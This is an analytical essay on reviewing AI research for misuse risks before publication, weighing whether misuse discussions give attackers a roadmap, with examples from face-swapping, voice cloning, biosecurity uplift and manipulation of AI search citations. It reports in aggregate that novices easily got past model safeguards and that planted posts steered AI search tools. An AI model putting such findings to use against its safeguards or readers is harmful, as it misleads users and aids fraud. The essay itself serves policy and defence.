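# Reviewing the downstream consequences of AI research early, without publishing a roadmap for misuse

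## The proposal and the problem it raises

Published research in artificial intelligence can do harm when someone uses it in a way its authors never intended. Since 2018 several groups of researchers have urged AI laboratories, conferences and journals to look for such uses before publication, and if possible while a project is still only an idea. A downstream-consequences review is a structured discussion or approval step that examines the eventual effects of research on society, called its downstream consequences, and changes a project's plans or outputs where necessary. The review requires somebody to write down how the work could cause harm, and a good description may help a reader who wants to misuse it.

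One example is video face-swapping, which puts one person's face onto footage of another while keeping the second person's expression, pose and lighting. Luo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams*, presented a system that does this at about 20 frames a second on a single graphics card and stays stable over videos up to ten minutes long. They intended it for film production, AI-generated drama and live streaming. Their ethics statement acknowledges that people can misuse realistic identity manipulation for impersonation, misinformation and non-consensual content, and that efficient streaming "may increase these risks". Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, had already pointed to people who used face-swapping tools to harass journalists.

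Suppose a reviewer sends the ethics statement back and asks for more detail. The authors could work out where people rely on a live face as proof of identity, what kept older tools from succeeding there, and which of those obstacles the new system removes. A company that verifies its customers by video would want to read that analysis, but so would a fraudster, who would be learning from the people who understand the system best. If the authors keep to general terms, they instruct nobody, but they also tell the company nothing new.

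The ethics sections of two other face-swapping papers from 2026 are general enough to fit almost any paper on the subject. *VFace* (2026) mentions the risk of "misleading or harmful media" and encourages safeguards. *GSwap* (2026), which covers swapping whole heads, acknowledges that misuse "may raise ethical issues" and requires users to present the output as synthetic.

### The basic terms

The fullest statement of the proposal is Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a white paper from a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups. It defines downstream consequences as both the direct effects of research and its second- and third-order effects, some of which become visible only much later. It distinguishes these from research ethics, which it defines as how researchers treat participants, data and workers during a study. For example,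 a face-swapping team could obtain consent from everyone in its training data and still build a tool that could be used for fraud.

Research is dual-use when it has a legitimate purpose but people could also use its results for harm. In biology, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity applies the term to research that someone could turn into a biological threat to public health or national security. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) applies it to AI as a whole, because the same systems and know-how serve both civilian and military purposes, and both good and bad ones. A label that broad doesn't help a reviewer much, because it covers every AI paper.

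In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He deliberately limits the definition to true information. False information also does damage, but correcting it is a remedy that isn't available for an accurate account of how to hurt people.

The central concept in a review is marginal capability, which means what a piece of research lets people do that they could not already do with what is available. Luo and colleagues report measurements that let a reviewer estimate this for face-swapping. InSwapper, an older and widely used tool, already runs at about 29 frames a second on the same card, faster than the new system, and scores higher on likeness to the source face. The new system makes somewhat smaller errors than InSwapper in head pose,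 expression and lighting, and it runs nearly twelve times as fast as DreamID-V, the model the team started from. The marginal capability is therefore roughly that a newer and more realistic kind of face-swapping can now run at live speed. Live face-swapping itself was already possible. Whether the change matters to an impersonator depends on whether realism or speed was holding them back.

Partnership on AI wanted authors to concentrate on this increment. Any improvement to facial recognition carries the risk that someone will use it for surveillance, and if each paper restates that risk, the discussions become generic and superficial. Researchers who make a small advance can cite a fuller treatment elsewhere and add a short statement, while those who make a large one should contribute more original thought. In a footnote, the white paper makes an exception for technologies with well-known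 harmful uses, which even a small improvement can push past a tipping point. For such a case, Partnership on AI preferred a separate review of the risk to another list of the harms.

### From an open question to six recommendations

Brundage and colleagues wrote their report after a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017 on what "bad actors" might do with AI. The measures they thought worth investigating included pre-publication risk assessment, which means analysing the risks of a capability if it became widely available, then deciding whether and how far to publish it. Computer security researchers already worked this way, often publishing a proof of concept but withholding the working attack. The report gives the example of AI software that imitates a particular person's voice. Criminals could use it for fraud and disinformation, but security researchers testing defences might benefit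 if it were openly available.

They asked whether some results, such as work on digital security or on attacks against machine-learning systems, should go through an assessment of this kind, or whether that would be premature. They also asked whether anyone could say in advance, with high confidence, which capabilities were likely to be abused. They stressed that openness lets researchers build on one another's work, and warned against using fear of misuse as an excuse for secrecy when the real motive is commercial. OpenAI's *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018), a summary by three of the people involved, lists the assessments among "potential solutions", but only for "certain bits of research".

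The question arose in practice a year later, in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, and withheld the trained model for fear of misuse. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports in *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community* that many machine-learning researchers saw the decision as a bid for attention that harmed academic openness, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt. Lawfare recounted that some critics proposed that the company rename itself "ClosedAI".

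In early March, Partnership on AI and OpenAI held a dinner to try the idea out. Guests acted as the review panel of an imaginary company and decided whether to publish a hypothetical breakthrough, in one scenario a breakthrough in video synthesis. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley (2019), in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, reported that many participants thought it easier to shape a technology's consequences while designing it than after finishing it. If a project is likely to do serious damage, it may be better never to start than to spend the money and then withhold the result. The 20 AI researchers who answered a short survey disagreed about review itself. One group held that openness remained best in almost all cases, another thought that review before publication might be useful, and a third favoured sharing within trusted circles. They did agree that if the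 field restricted openness at all, it should adopt common rules rather than leave each laboratory to set its own.

Two years of further meetings led to the white paper of May 2021. In the meantime NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, had begun to require a "broader impact statement" with each submission. Partnership on AI found the community still divided, with some researchers regarding the consequences of their work as none of their business and others feeling responsible but having no idea what to do. It sided with the second group, on the ground that researchers are members of society and know their own work best, and offered the white paper as a first step and a basis for discussion. Most of the document concerns the moment of publication. Its six recommendations go to three audiences, two to each:

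1. Individual researchers should report more in their papers: the size of the contribution and the motive for it, the likely downstream consequences, and the amount of computation used. The last figure indicates, among other things, what a malicious actor would need in order to train a similar model.
2. Researchers should make conversation about downstream consequences a normal part of research, for instance by holding seminars and by asking colleagues in other disciplines what they foresee.
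3. Research leaders should review downstream consequences earlier, starting when a team first forms its ideas. The review can be anything from a regular discussion to a formal approval process.
4. Research leaders should commend people who point out negative consequences, since many keep quiet for fear of losing funding, a publication or their good name.
5. Conferences and journals should have peer reviewers judge whether authors have engaged seriously with the consequences, much as they judge whether authors know the earlier literature.
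6. Conferences and journals should set up a separate process, with experts from several disciplines, to decide what to do about papers that pose a significant risk.

For research on video manipulation, such as face-swapping, that could produce non-consensual deepfakes, Partnership on AI advised authors to name the legitimate uses, such as digital effects in films, and to mention countermeasures, such as software that detects manipulated images. A discussion of the harmful uses should balance these points.

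### The roadmap warning

A late section of the white paper covers the risks of its own recommendations, including the burden on researchers, resentment of clumsy bureaucracy and a false sense of security. In it, Partnership on AI conceded that asking authors to reflect on misuse might unintentionally provide a "roadmap" for malicious actors. The published misuse discussion would then itself be an information hazard. In one sentence, the white paper proposes that authors still be required to submit the discussion for review, but that parts of it be redacted before publication. It does not specify who would choose the redactions or who would keep the full version.

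On the web page of its publication-norms project, Partnership on AI had already asked whether publishing potential harms could give bad actors ideas, and whether conferences might require a discussion of risks without publishing it. It also asked whether people who want to cause harm lack ideas or resources, and the seriousness of the problem depends on the answer. Reading that face-swapping can be used for impersonation might help a lot if someone has the skill and computing power but not the idea, but it does little for someone who has the idea and lacks the skill or computing power.

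Partnership on AI makes its third recommendation, early review, because a team that sees a risk in time can change its plans, so that conferences and journals "should rarely need to withhold the publication of papers". It did not argue that early review prevents roadmaps. The roadmap warning concerns the text of the misuse discussion and applies regardless of when that text was written, because an analysis from the first month of a project is as instructive in print as one from the night before the deadline.

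Early review avoids publishing a roadmap for misuse only if it leads the team to change the project or withhold the sensitive analysis. The face-swapping team might decide to offer its system only through a service that checks consent and labels the output. Many of the abuses it feared would then no longer apply to the released system, though the analysis might still interest someone able to build the original design. Or the team might go ahead as planned, keep the full analysis in the review file and publish a shorter one. But a team could also follow the third recommendation exactly and still publish a roadmap, if it met early, wrote a thorough account of possible abuses, changed nothing and attached the account to the paper as an appendix.

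The advice about marginal capability makes this harder. The white paper offers it as a way to fix empty statements by making them specific, but specific statements are also more useful to an attacker. *Adaptive Identity Anchoring* (Robbins, 2026) proposes, so far without experiments, a way to correct a visible flaw in swapped faces. An honest statement of what the method adds has to include the fact that it would remove one of the signs viewers might use to recognise a forgery. Redacting the ethics statement would protect very little here, because the flaw and its correction are the subject of the paper and appear in its abstract.

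Redaction also depends on a reviewer receiving the unredacted text. Partnership on AI observed that AI research sometimes bypasses peer review, and its first recommendation asks authors to discuss consequences in those papers too. A team that posts its work directly online has nobody to send the full version to, unless its own laboratory runs a review. The seminars in the second recommendation raise a similar problem because a speaker can't redact what the audience has already heard.

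Some authors now make a similar cut on their own initiative. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) studies how easily public posts can influence the sources that AI search tools cite. The paper acknowledges that manipulators could repurpose its method, especially the part that identifies high-value targets. It still publishes the measurements, arguing that commercial services already sell such manipulation, that the numbers are more useful to defenders than to attackers, and that without them nobody could judge how serious the problem is. It withholds the templates for generating content and other tools that would make misuse easier. This resembles the white paper's remedy, but it removes the tools and keeps the discussion of misuse in the paper. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contains a more formal scheme for the same tension, with four levels of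 disclosure.

Partnership on AI held that the responsible course for most research is to publish as widely as possible, so that society gets the benefits and other people can uncover, study and reduce the harms. It reserved redaction and staged release (publishing in steps and watching for misuse between them) for rare cases in which the risks outweigh the benefits of openness. Fake video shows why openness is the default even for a worrying technology. Someone who finds a security flaw in a program can privately warn the company that maintains it, but Partnership on AI pointed out that with realistic fake video the weakness lies in human eyesight, so there is no obvious person to warn. A researcher could warn people who build detectors, but anyone can claim to be one of them, and it is hard to find the right people without announcing that the technique exists.

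## How a discussion of misuse can help an attacker

Knowing that a technique exists can help someone misuse it, even without instructions. Bostrom sorted information hazards by the form in which the information travels, and four of his types cover most of what a misuse discussion could give away: data, idea, attention and template hazards. The example of a rare orchid that collectors would dig up if they could find it can illustrate how the four differ.

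A data hazard arises from specific data, such as the map coordinates of the plants. Bostrom's examples are a pathogen's genetic sequence and the blueprint of a nuclear weapon. An idea hazard arises from a general idea, even without the details. If a botanist mentions in an interview that the orchid does well in abandoned quarries, a keen collector can use a map to find likely sites. Bostrom adds that a demonstration alone is sometimes enough to create a hazard, because knowing that something is possible makes others more likely to try to repeat it and succeed.

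An attention hazard arises when someone points to ideas or data that are already public. If a magazine compiled a list of the five least guarded orchid sites from public records, the list would save a thief weeks of work. Bostrom argues that there are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary faces a "vast search task", and anyone who picks out the most potent options shortens the search. An author therefore can't dismiss the problem by showing that the information was already in print. This is a problem for a misuse review, whose purpose is to pick out the most serious dangers. Bostrom observed that the better defenders focus on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions may be to an enemy.

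In Bostrom's term "template hazard", a template is something people pick up by imitation, such as a process, a way of organising a group or the conduct of a role model. If a gang of orchid thieves gets past the wardens by posing as a survey team, and a newspaper describes how they divided the work, other gangs can copy the arrangement even if the article doesn't reveal where any orchids grow.

Bostrom also warned that clumsy secrecy often backfires, since an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable. He cited *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A conspicuous gap in a misuse discussion might attract similar interest. Bostrom's typology helps a reviewer recognise hazards, but he did not estimate how common or serious any of them are.

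### The parts of a roadmap

A complete roadmap for misuse has five parts: a goal worth pursuing, proof that it is feasible, a method, the obstacles and how to overcome them, and the weak points of current defences. An attacker who already has four of these may need only the fifth, so a short passage that supplies it can help them a great deal, even if it would not help another reader.

A typical impact statement gives an attacker's goal and little else. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected all 1,898 statements from the NeurIPS conference of 2020, the year it required them. The median length was 138 words, which is enough to name a harm but hardly enough to explain how to commit it. About one in ten effectively declined to discuss the subject, and the shortest read only "Not applicable". The longest statement in the collection, from OpenAI's paper on its GPT-3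 language model, ran to 4,337 words. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), a close reading of 300 of the same statements, found a recurring remark that some malicious actor could misuse the technology, for instance to spread fake news or impersonate people. Other statements mentioned only benefits.

NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist the following year, but brief and general statements remain common elsewhere. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) found that researchers in that field often leave the statement out or write one that doesn't engage with the ethics of their work. *Tool-Genesis* (2026), a paper on AI agents that build their own tools, still has its conference's instructions to authors where the impact statement should be. For papers whose consequences are well established, the instructions offer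 a ready-made sentence from which an attacker could learn nothing. It states that the work has many potential consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here".

The technical paper usually supplies the next three parts. Its results prove feasibility, and its main sections set out the method. Its introduction tends to cover the obstacles, because authors can't show that they have achieved something without explaining why earlier attempts fell short.

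Research on defence is more likely to reveal the weak points of defences. King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, surveys ways to tell synthetic speech from real speech and suggests several new signs that a detector might look for. He notes that once one of these signs proves effective, the obvious attack is for forgers to alter that property of the fake. Partnership on AI recognised the same difficulty in a footnote on papers that demonstrate attacks, noting that researchers need to warn their colleagues of a vulnerability without providing an easy way to exploit it.

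For someone who already has the technical paper, an ordinary impact statement mainly adds the connection between the result and a harmful purpose. That connection is obvious for voice cloning, but it might not be for a paper on scheduling deliveries, where a single sentence pointing it out could be an idea hazard.

### Voice impersonation at three levels of detail

In January 2023, Wang, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft presented VALL-E in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*. The system can read any text aloud in a person's voice after hearing three seconds of their speech. It was trained on 60,000 hours of English speech from more than 7,000 people. One obvious misuse is phone fraud, in which a criminal imitates someone the victim trusts. An author could discuss this risk by giving a generic warning, stating what the system adds to what criminals can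 already do, or describing how to carry out the fraud.

Wang and colleagues gave a generic warning that people might misuse the model to fool voice identification or impersonate a particular speaker. Two later papers, *NaturalSpeech 3* (2024) and *VALL-E 2* (2024), contain almost the same sentence, although the second also reports that its synthetic speech has reached human parity. In April 2026 the *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (2026) warned of fraud, disinformation and violations of personal autonomy, and in November *M5-TTS* (2026) warned of impersonation, fraud, harassment and misleading recordings. Over the same period the danger changed. King describes the recent gain in naturalness as a step change, because listeners may now believe they are hearing a real person. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026) links cloning from short samples to more sophisticated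 financial fraud, in which callers pose as trusted individuals to get large transfers authorised. The warnings in the model papers are nearly interchangeable, and too general to teach either a fraudster or a bank anything.

Stating the marginal capability takes more work. Wang and colleagues credit two systems from 2018 with high-quality results from three seconds of audio, but only for speakers similar to those in the training data, and quality fell for strangers. VALL-E could imitate a stranger closely without any further training, and it could also preserve the emotion and background acoustics of the sample. In one listening test it beat the best earlier system by 0.93 points on likeness to the speaker, but by only 0.12 on naturalness. A specific misuse statement would therefore be that a few seconds of a stranger's speech are now enough for a close imitation, and that a voice on the telephone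 is weaker evidence of identity than it was. A bank could respond to this statement by adding a second check, but a fraudster could also learn from it that a short clip is enough.

An operational account would explain how to carry out such a fraud step by step, from choosing a victim and a voice to selecting the software, handling the conversation and passing the checks on the caller. It would also report what failed in trials and how to fix it. It would contain all five parts of a roadmap, and a reader could follow it without solving any problem alone. A bank does not need such an account to be published, because it can hire specialists to test its procedures in private.

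| Part of a roadmap | Voice impersonation | Where a reader usually finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Passing as a trusted person on the telephone | Generic warning |
| Proof of feasibility | Listening tests with unfamiliar speakers | Abstract and results |
| Method | Model design, training data, sometimes the model itself | Technical sections and code release |
| Obstacles and solutions | Why earlier systems failed on strangers' voices | Introduction and technical sections |
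| Weak points of defences | Which identity checks fail, and why | Research on detection and attacks |

The white paper's advice to discuss marginal capability therefore helps both the bank and the fraudster. This conflict is mild if the advance is small, because researchers can then discuss marginal capability without revealing anything useful to an attacker. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences* quotes a 2020 statement in which researchers say that their method improves on existing capabilities and is unlikely to help anyone misuse technology "already available to anyone".

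Partnership on AI wanted more original thought about the consequences of large advances, particularly when researchers make a technology with known harmful uses vastly more scalable. If researchers follow this advice, the fullest and most specific discussions of misuse will appear in the papers reporting the largest advances, which attackers have the most reason to read.

The conflict is smaller than it looks for VALL-E, because the abstract already advertises that the system can imitate a voice from a three-second sample and preserve the acoustics of the recording. A specific misuse statement would have added the link to fraud, which is an attention hazard, and a general remark that telephone checks are a weak point. Naming a bank or a verification product that the system could defeat would have brought the statement closer to an operational account. Such statements are also hard to write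 well. *Position* (2025), a paper on the evaluation of synthetic speech, points out that standard tests largely ignore malicious uses, so an author who wants to be specific about fraud has little to draw on besides listening scores.

What a team releases alongside a paper may matter more than the paper's wording. The *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* urges others to consider safeguards such as watermarks and checks on the speaker's consent, and announces in the same section that the trained model is public. A working model helps a would-be impersonator far more than any paragraph about impersonation. *HEAR Who Said What* (2026), which used cloned voices to test whether AI systems can tell speakers apart, instead offered the cloned audio only to approved researchers, a form of tiered access.

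### Two papers that published the finding and withheld the instructions

Some research findings are themselves hazardous, and shortening the impact statement doesn't make them safe. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested how much language models help people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. It compared novices who could use several leading models with novices who had only the ordinary internet, on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Ten participants without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47, who had technical training and could program, typically did one long task each, with or without the models, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

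Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), so the abstract's phrase "4.16× more accurate" somewhat overstates the gain. Novices with access did better than those without it on seven of the eight sets. They also beat experts working without language models on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models alone often scored higher than the assisted novices. Nearly 90% of the assisted participants gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

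The study covered only work at a computer, and Zhang and colleagues leave open how the results would carry over to a laboratory. Participants also knew which condition they were in, which could have affected their effort. But the models date from 2025, and much stronger ones are now available.

In their impact statement, Zhang and colleagues call the finding a "barrier-lowering" attention hazard, because anyone who reads it learns that a general-purpose chatbot can supply some of the expertise that novices used to lack. They published it anyway, arguing that concealment would hide a rapidly changing risk from the people who have to design training, access controls and regulation. They say they focused on aggregated results and left out any operational or instructional detail that could make misuse easier.

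Of the five parts, the paper supplies a goal, good evidence of feasibility and, in the figure on safeguards, general evidence that one defence is weak. It omits the method and the solutions to obstacles. This seems a reasonable limit, because a government deciding whether to demand stronger safeguards needs evidence of feasibility and weakness but does not need a protocol. However, the paper names the models and gives scores for each set of problems, so a careful reader can still see where the help was greatest.

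*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, published in October 2026, discloses more. The researchers collected 17,211 citations from ten AI search tools and identified the websites each tool cites most often. They then tested 22 publishing platforms connected with those sites and found that 15 had low or medium barriers to opening an account and posting. When they published articles about an invented concept, eight of the ten tools cited the articles within seven days. Finally, they paid a marketing firm $14 to promote an invented research topic. The firm put up 13 posts in under half an hour, and one of the search tools cited one of the posts within another hour.

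This paper's misuse discussion is hard to separate from its results. Ranking the sites that a search tool cites most, and measuring how easily a stranger can post on them, reveals a weakness and also produces a list of targets. The templates that the team withheld can be used directly to generate articles, so despite their name they are closer to Bostrom's data hazard than to his template hazard. The team also reported the findings to the operators of all ten tools, six of whom acknowledged the report.

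The team argues that such manipulation is already on sale, citing its purchase and a survey of 13 firms that offer to raise a client's visibility in AI answers. Six of those firms advertised coordinated posting across several platforms. This is good evidence that the service exists, but the team made only one purchase and did not estimate how often such services work. The argument also applies less to a manipulator who prefers to work alone, and now knows where to begin, than to one who would have paid a firm anyway. The team judged that the numbers would help defenders more than attackers, but that depends partly on whether the search companies act on them.

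### Evidence that attackers use published research

One objection to this worry is that attackers don't read impact statements. Studies of sexual deepfakes provide some of the most detailed evidence on what offenders read and use, and they show heavy use of published models and code. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) analysed 282,154 comments on the forum 4chan and 78,308 posts and comments on Reddit from June to November 2025. On 4chan, it found 156 small add-on files that adapt an image-generating model to depict a particular person, aimed at 141 female celebrities. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted 810 variants of Stable Diffusion, an openly released image model, that target identifiable people. All but 11 were on the model-sharing site Civitai. People had downloaded similar variants of a newer model, Flux, more than 700,000 times.

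Some of the code came from developers who already knew how it could be misused and would have learned nothing new from a discussion of misuse. According to *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025), the creators of DeepFaceLab, a popular open face-swapping program, also built the website MrDeepFakes to encourage people to use the program, and the site became the largest of its kind.

These offenders seem to learn mostly from one another. Medeiros and colleagues describe forum members they call educators, who write guides, collect links and help beginners when something goes wrong. The researchers linked educators to 56.3% of the cases in which a newcomer went on to create images. They also cite earlier evidence that activity on technical forums jumped after news coverage of DeepNude, an app that produced fake nude pictures. That fits Bostrom's account of attention hazards, though the attention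 came from the press, not from a paper's ethics section.

None of these three studies documents an offender who took an idea from a misuse discussion, so there is very little direct evidence that such discussions give attackers a roadmap. This lack of evidence doesn't prove much, because the studies examined shared files, tools and advice, and a person who got an idea from a paper would have little reason to mention it on an anonymous forum.

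The AI-search study contains a closer case, though a commercial one. It credits a 2024 paper by Aggarwal and colleagues with introducing "generative engine optimization", which means writing web pages so that AI systems feature them more prominently in their answers. Firms now sell services under that name, so at least the name seems to have moved from research into the market within two years. The firms may not have needed the paper, since marketers were trying to influence search results long before it was published. If they did use it, they would have drawn on its main contribution rather than on a warning about misuse.

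Zhang and colleagues also gave all the participants the key published paper for one of the eight sets, a long virology task. Novices with language models scored slightly lower on it than those without, 0.534 against 0.582, a difference too small to mean much. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper removed much of the models' advantage, because the novices only had to interpret it and no longer had to search the literature. This explanation is tentative, since nobody attempted the task without the paper and an error in the participants' instructions also affected the results. If it is right, being told which paper to read was a large part of the help, which is what one would expect from an attention hazard.

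The objection is therefore sound for the ordinary impact statement, which names a goal that criminals already have. It is weaker for a paper whose harmful use isn't obvious, or whose misuse discussion identifies a particular weakness. It also assumes that each attacker would have to read the paper, but on the forums, one educator who understands a paper can write a guide for everyone else. A language model with access to the literature could likewise pass on a misuse discussion to someone who would never have opened the paper. Over 90% of the assisted novices in Zhang and colleagues' study used language models for research.

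## Estimating whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

A paper that helps attackers may help defenders more. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, worked out how to compare the two effects. They were responding to the dispute over GPT-2, in which both sides borrowed arguments from computer security. OpenAI described its staged release as "an experiment in responsible disclosure", the practice of telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Teams that later published similar models replied that malicious actors would build their own anyway, and that defenders need to study an attack to prepare for it. Those replies often hold for software flaws, but Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that they hold for AI research. They listed the factors that determine, in any field, whether publication helps attackers or defenders more.

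The analysis covers only security, and mainly deliberate misuse. It leaves out other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth and scientific progress, so its result was meant to be one input to a decision.

### The factors on each side

Publication gives attackers nothing if they would have had the knowledge anyway, either by making the discovery themselves or by hearing of it from one another. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. They exclude the argument, often made by researchers, that some other group will soon publish the same thing, because every team could use it and then every team would publish. They want researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

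Attackers may not read or understand a paper, and those who learn something new from it still have to be able to use it. The paper may contain everything needed to do the harm, or they may also need money, equipment and further know-how.

Publication most helps people who can apply a result but could not have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and it differs for each part of a release. A new scientific idea mostly helps highly capable groups that were already close to finding it. Code helps people who could not have written it from the paper, and a trained model helps people who could not afford to train one.

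Defenders also benefit from a warning only if it tells them something new. If a technology has a single obvious misuse, a warning about it is redundant. Otherwise, the warning's value depends on how many more people start looking for a solution and whether a good one exists. A small change can fix some weaknesses, but others are part of the system's basic design. Somebody then has to spread the solution, which is easy if only a website's owner has to act and hard if millions of people do.

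A case from 2003 shows how much this last factor matters. The researcher Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Blaze said there was no simple and complete remedy short of giving up master keys, and owners all over the world would have had to change their locks by hand. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible, but Blaze came from computer security, where researchers routinely publish flaws.

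### Why software flaws are a special case

Disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers because nearly every factor favours defence. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Attackers are also fairly likely to find the flaw themselves, since software flaws are plentiful and finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. Publication therefore does little harm once the maker has had time to prepare a patch. Publishing designs for uranium centrifuges is the opposite extreme. If scientists had done so in the 1960s, India and Pakistan could have used the designs to build nuclear weapons that threatened each other's cities, but not to protect their own.

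Even for software, recent records show that defenders are slower than this account implies. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of how AI is changing the search for software flaws, examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes reports of flaws to vendors. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year since 2016. Outside maintainers fixed only 5 to 26% of the flaws that finders reported in bulk, compared with 58 to 94% in programmes that selected their reports carefully. A reviewer therefore needs to ask whether anyone is likely to fix a flaw, even if a fix is possible.

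Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI research is different because AI automates tasks that normally require a human, so its misuse often exploits a social habit. They cite criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The vulnerability is that people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that programmers can't patch. Forgers can adapt to software that detects fake speech, and running it on ordinary calls could mean paying to monitor them and wrongly flagging genuine conversations. If the defender is a large technology company with its own AI researchers, it may well already know what a paper would reveal.

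Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases. They reasoned from examples and did not count cases, so the size of that fraction is unclear. They also expected the balance to vary within the field. A paper on using AI to find software flaws, for instance, has more in common with computer security than with voice cloning.

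Publication can't help defenders much if few researchers work on defence. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. Only eight reported the weaknesses they found, restricted access or gave defenders specific advice, or 17 if generic advice counts. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) offers a likely reason. An attack paper only has to show that a trusted system fails, while a defence paper has to claim that a method withstands every attack its authors tried, and a later attack may refute it.

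### A worked example

A simple formula, meant only as an illustration, combines these factors:

Change in attacks = (attackers reached × share who lacked the knowledge × share able to use it × attacks each) − attacks prevented because defenders learned

Suppose a paper describes a new way to commit an existing kind of fraud. The numbers in this example are invented. The paper reaches 100 potential attackers, 20% of whom did not already know the method. Of those, 10% can use it, and each commits five attacks, so the paper causes 100 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 5 = 10 extra attacks. Suppose also that 200 attacks of this kind would have happened anyway, and that the paper leads defenders to a fix that stops some of those 200.

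| What the team publishes | Extra attacks | Attacks prevented | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, and the fix stops 30% of 200 attacks | 10 | 60 | 50 fewer |
| Everything, and the fix stops 2% of 200 attacks | 10 | 4 | 6 more |
| The finding without the method, and defenders still prevent 4 attacks | 1 | 4 | 3 fewer |

With these numbers, full publication breaks even if the fix stops 5% of the attacks. The result depends heavily on the 200 attacks that would have happened anyway. If nobody would commit this kind of fraud without the paper, defenders can only prevent attacks that the paper itself causes.

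A reviewer needs to estimate the share of attackers able to use the result among those who did not already know it. They are probably less skilled than attackers in general, since the most skilled are the most likely to have made the discovery already. A reviewer who uses the share for all attackers will overstate the danger.

In the last row, withholding the method beats publishing it because we assume defenders don't need it, which is often reasonable. Shevlane and Dafoe note that people planning shelters would benefit from knowing the size of a nuclear explosion, but not from knowing how to build the bomb. If defenders did need the method, for instance to train a detector, they might prevent no attacks without it, and withholding it could then lead to one extra attack.

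### Which numbers a reviewer can find out

Reviewers can estimate the share of people who lacked the knowledge by searching the literature and trying the tools already available. They can measure the share able to use it by giving a task to people of known skill, but this is slow. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial comparing novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, on five laboratory tasks. The trial took 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Few teams could run a trial like this for an ordinary paper, so most will have to ask colleagues for a judgement.

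Researchers can partly test the effect of a fix. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attack and repair software in five private test environments. The agents scored higher at repair in two environments and higher at attack in three. In 524 tests in which the original attack no longer worked, another attack succeeded 92 times. A fix that stops a published attack may therefore stop only some of the attacks that follow, and tests can't show how many users will install it.

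The other two quantities, the number of attackers reached and the number of attacks each will make, are mostly guesses. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built a much more detailed model of what AI adds to cybercrime, using the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. For one type of attack, they asked nine cybersecurity experts for estimates, let them discuss their disagreements, and asked again. The experts' estimates varied far more for quantities, such as attackers and attempts, than for probabilities, and the spread grew as the AI systems became more capable. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage. They published them so that experts could see where they disagree, and a review panel could use the simple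 formula to find where its own members disagree.

### Plausibility, performance and observed use

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) sorts the evidence about a possible misuse of an AI system into three stages: plausibility, performance and observed use. For example, someone might use a language model to write fake letters from voters to politicians.

At the plausibility stage, testers find out whether the system can do this at all, usually by red-teaming, or trying to misuse it as an adversary would. One convincing letter is enough to show that it can. Failing to get one is weaker evidence that it can't, because a better prompt or additional tools might bring out an ability the testers missed. Goldstein and Sastry therefore suggest a safety margin, so that misuse still counts as plausible if the system comes close.

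At the performance stage, researchers measure how well the system does the job and whether it outperforms the alternatives. Goldstein and Sastry describe an experiment in which researchers sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by people and some by a language model. The legislators answered the AI-written letters only a few per cent less often. This is good evidence that the letters work, but someone planning a campaign would also compare the cost and effort of using the model with those of hiring writers.

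Observed use covers who misuses the system in practice, for what purpose, and how often. AI companies can monitor their users, and journalists can investigate suspected campaigns. Both will miss cases, because a single letter looks innocent unless the investigator knows how the sender is distributing it. The cases they find may also differ from those they miss.

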